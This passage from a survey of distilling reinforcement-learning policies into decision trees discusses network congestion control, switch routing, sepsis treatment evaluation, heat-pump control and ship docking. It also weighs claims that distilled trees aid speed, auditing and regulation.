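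Fuhrer and colleagues then tested the trees on 64 machines with production network cards and standard test traffic. They compared the trees with two hand-designed methods, DCQCN and Swift, and wrote their own version of Swift because it had no official implementation. Only the trees controlled congestion in every type of test, though DCQCN carried slightly more useful data when many machines sent to one.

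Switches, which forward packets between machines, are an even more restricted place to run a policy. A programmable switch looks up parts of each packet in a table and carries out the matching action. *SPLIDT*, by Parvez, Zulfiqar and colleagues, notes that decision trees suit these tables well. However, most work on trees in switches uses them to classify traffic rather than control it. *CyberSentinel* (2024) identifies only one earlier line of work that ran a distilled binary tree on a switch.

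Angi, Sacco and colleagues (2024), in *Routing with ART*, distilled a policy for routing packets through network switches. Each switch has a neural network that learns which exit to use for a packet from the packet's destination, its size and how busy the exits are. After every 1,000 packets, ART distils the neural network into a decision tree and loads the tree's first two levels into the switch. One-level trees agreed with the neural networks about 60 per cent of the time, and two-level trees 99.9 per cent.

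A two-level tree has at most four leaves, so such high agreement suggests that each network was following a very simple rule at the time of the test. The tree mainly tests destination and size. If a tree never tests how busy the exits are, it can respond to congestion only when ART replaces it. ART was slower than ordinary routing when the network carried 10 to 20 per cent of its capacity, and faster from 30 per cent upwards. These results come from an emulated network with software switches, so they do not show how well ART would run on switch hardware.

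### Treatment policies and patient records

A doctor would have good reason to want a readable policy before following its advice. In the sepsis studies considered here, however, researchers learned treatment policies from hospital records but did not distill them into trees. Any tree distilled from such a policy would have the same evaluation problem as the policy itself.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which organs begin to fail. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a policy that uses 48 measurements and facts about a patient to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Every four hours, the policy chooses one of five dose levels for each treatment, which gives 25 possible actions. The aim is to maximise 90-day survival.

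Researchers cannot let an untested policy treat patients to see how many survive. They instead estimate its return from records of what doctors did, which is called off-policy evaluation. One standard method gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. For *n* patients, the estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ_i *G*_i Π_t *π*(*s*_t, *a*_t) / *b*(*s*_t, *a*_t),

where *G*_i is the outcome for patient *i*, *π* is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded treatment, *b* is the probability that a doctor would have chosen it, and the product runs over patient *i*'s treatment periods.

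An ordinary decision tree always recommends one action, so *π* is either 1 or 0, and a patient whose doctor departed from the tree's advice even once adds nothing to the estimate. Suppose doctors have a 50% chance of choosing the tree's dose in each four-hour period. Over two days, or 12 periods, only one patient in 4,096 receives exactly the recommended treatment, and the formula counts that patient 4,096 times. A few unusual recoveries could make a poor policy look excellent.

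More records reduce this problem but not a second one, which is that doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. Suppose there are 100 severe and 100 mild cases, and a high dose lowers the death rate from 50 to 40 per cent in severe cases and from 10 to 8 per cent in mild ones. If doctors give it to 80 of the severe cases and 10 of the mild ones, about 36 per cent of the patients on the high dose die, compared with 17 per cent of the others, so the dose looks harmful even though it helps both groups. An analysis can correct for this only if the records include the information doctors used to judge severity.

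Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that reinforcement learning was biased against aggressive treatment for this reason. They developed a method to reduce the bias and to identify treatments that rarely appear in the data. A tree that copied the biased policy perfectly would also copy the bias, though a doctor reading the tree might notice that it withheld drugs from the sickest patients.

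Encouraging results call for similar caution. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* reports that the learned policy had a higher estimated value than doctors' decisions, and that patients died least often when their treatment was close to its recommendations. But those patients may have been easier to save for other reasons. Raghu and Komorowski (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, report improved policies when they blended learned advice with doctors' usual practice. A policy close to that practice is also easier to evaluate, because more of the records match it. But recorded data cannot show how patients would respond to a treatment that doctors never gave in their situation.

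Relying on patient records also limits how a tree can learn, because a DAgger loop would require letting an untested tree treat real patients. Researchers could use a simulated patient instead, but the tree would then depend on how accurate the simulation is.

### Heating a house and docking a ship

Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, trained decision trees to copy a neural network that controls the heating in a simulated building. Every input has a plain meaning: the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature. The network chooses among five power levels and loses reward for discomfort and electricity costs.

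Earlier methods gave soft trees the same depth everywhere and trained all their tests together. The new method trains one test at a time, then freezes it. It then extends the leaf whose action distribution differs most from the teacher's, so complicated situations get longer branches than simple ones. Hardening then reduces each test to a single input.

The researchers compared the two kinds of tree at sizes of 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests, using two months of data for training and 14 other days for testing. They report that, with enough tests, the asymmetric trees came closer to the teacher's average daily reward. The results appear only as box plots, and 14 days in one simulated building are a small sample. The gain in readability is also uncertain, because a full tree with 31 tests uses five of them for any decision, while an asymmetric tree of the same size can use more on its longest branch.

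In the heat-pump study the tree can take over control, whereas in Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, the network keeps steering. It brings a ship to its berth in a simulation of Trondheim harbour by setting the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them. A tree with linear formulas in its leaves runs at the same time and shows how much each of the nine inputs contributed to each command. The contribution of input *f* is

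*a*_f *x*_f / Σ_j |*a*_j *x*_j|,

where *x*_f is the input's value and *a*_f is its weight in the active leaf. If the distance to the berth adds 30 kilonewtons to a thruster's force and the ship's speed subtracts 10, their contributions are 0.75 and −0.25.

This calculation can miss an input that matters. When the ship points exactly the right way, its heading error is zero, so the heading's contribution is also zero, even if the correct heading is the reason the network is not turning the ship. The calculation also leaves out the tests on the path to the leaf.

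The tree had 681 leaves, and its commands differed from the network's by an average of 8 to 9 per cent of each thruster setting's range. The largest errors usually occurred far from the harbour. When the errors are large, the display may explain a command that the ship is not carrying out. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, made smaller trees, with 100 and 312 leaves, by testing position first, then obstacles, then speed. They also designed separate displays for developers and seafarers. Developers see every input and the gap between the tree's commands and the network's. Seafarers, who may have only moments to decide whether to intervene, see the inputs combined into distance, speed, obstacles and heading.

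### Speed, small hardware, audit and regulation

The strongest evidence is that distilled trees run faster and on small hardware, because the network cards ran the trees within a limit that the neural networks exceeded. Distilling a policy into a smaller model can also save computing power. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) describes this as a way to meet the limits of radio equipment, and does not aim for a readable policy. For congestion control, however, the smaller neural network was still too slow.

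A network card can run ten trees and add up their outputs in under a microsecond, but a person would have to follow ten paths to explain one decision. To understand their policy, Fuhrer and colleagues fed it nine combinations of past and present congestion and recorded its responses, rather than reading the trees. They could have run the same test on the neural network. The policy cut the sending rate by 11 per cent when a quiet link suddenly became congested, but by only 6 per cent when the congestion had already been there.

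The best evidence that distilled policies help with auditing is the improvement to Pensieve, which came from reading the top of a tree whose 200 leaves few people would read in full. The heat-pump study assumes that trees with fewer tests are easier to understand, but its experiment measures only reward. It argues that companies are responsible for what their products do and that customers may demand explanations. Daikin, which makes heat pumps, funded the work, so the commercial interest is real.

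The case for using distilled policies in regulation is even weaker. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that their trees could help with the safety assurance of autonomous ships, but a low average error does not show that an assessor would accept a tree as evidence about the network. Researchers could test directly whether the trees help by planting a fault in the docking network and asking assessors to find it, some with the tree's explanations and some without.
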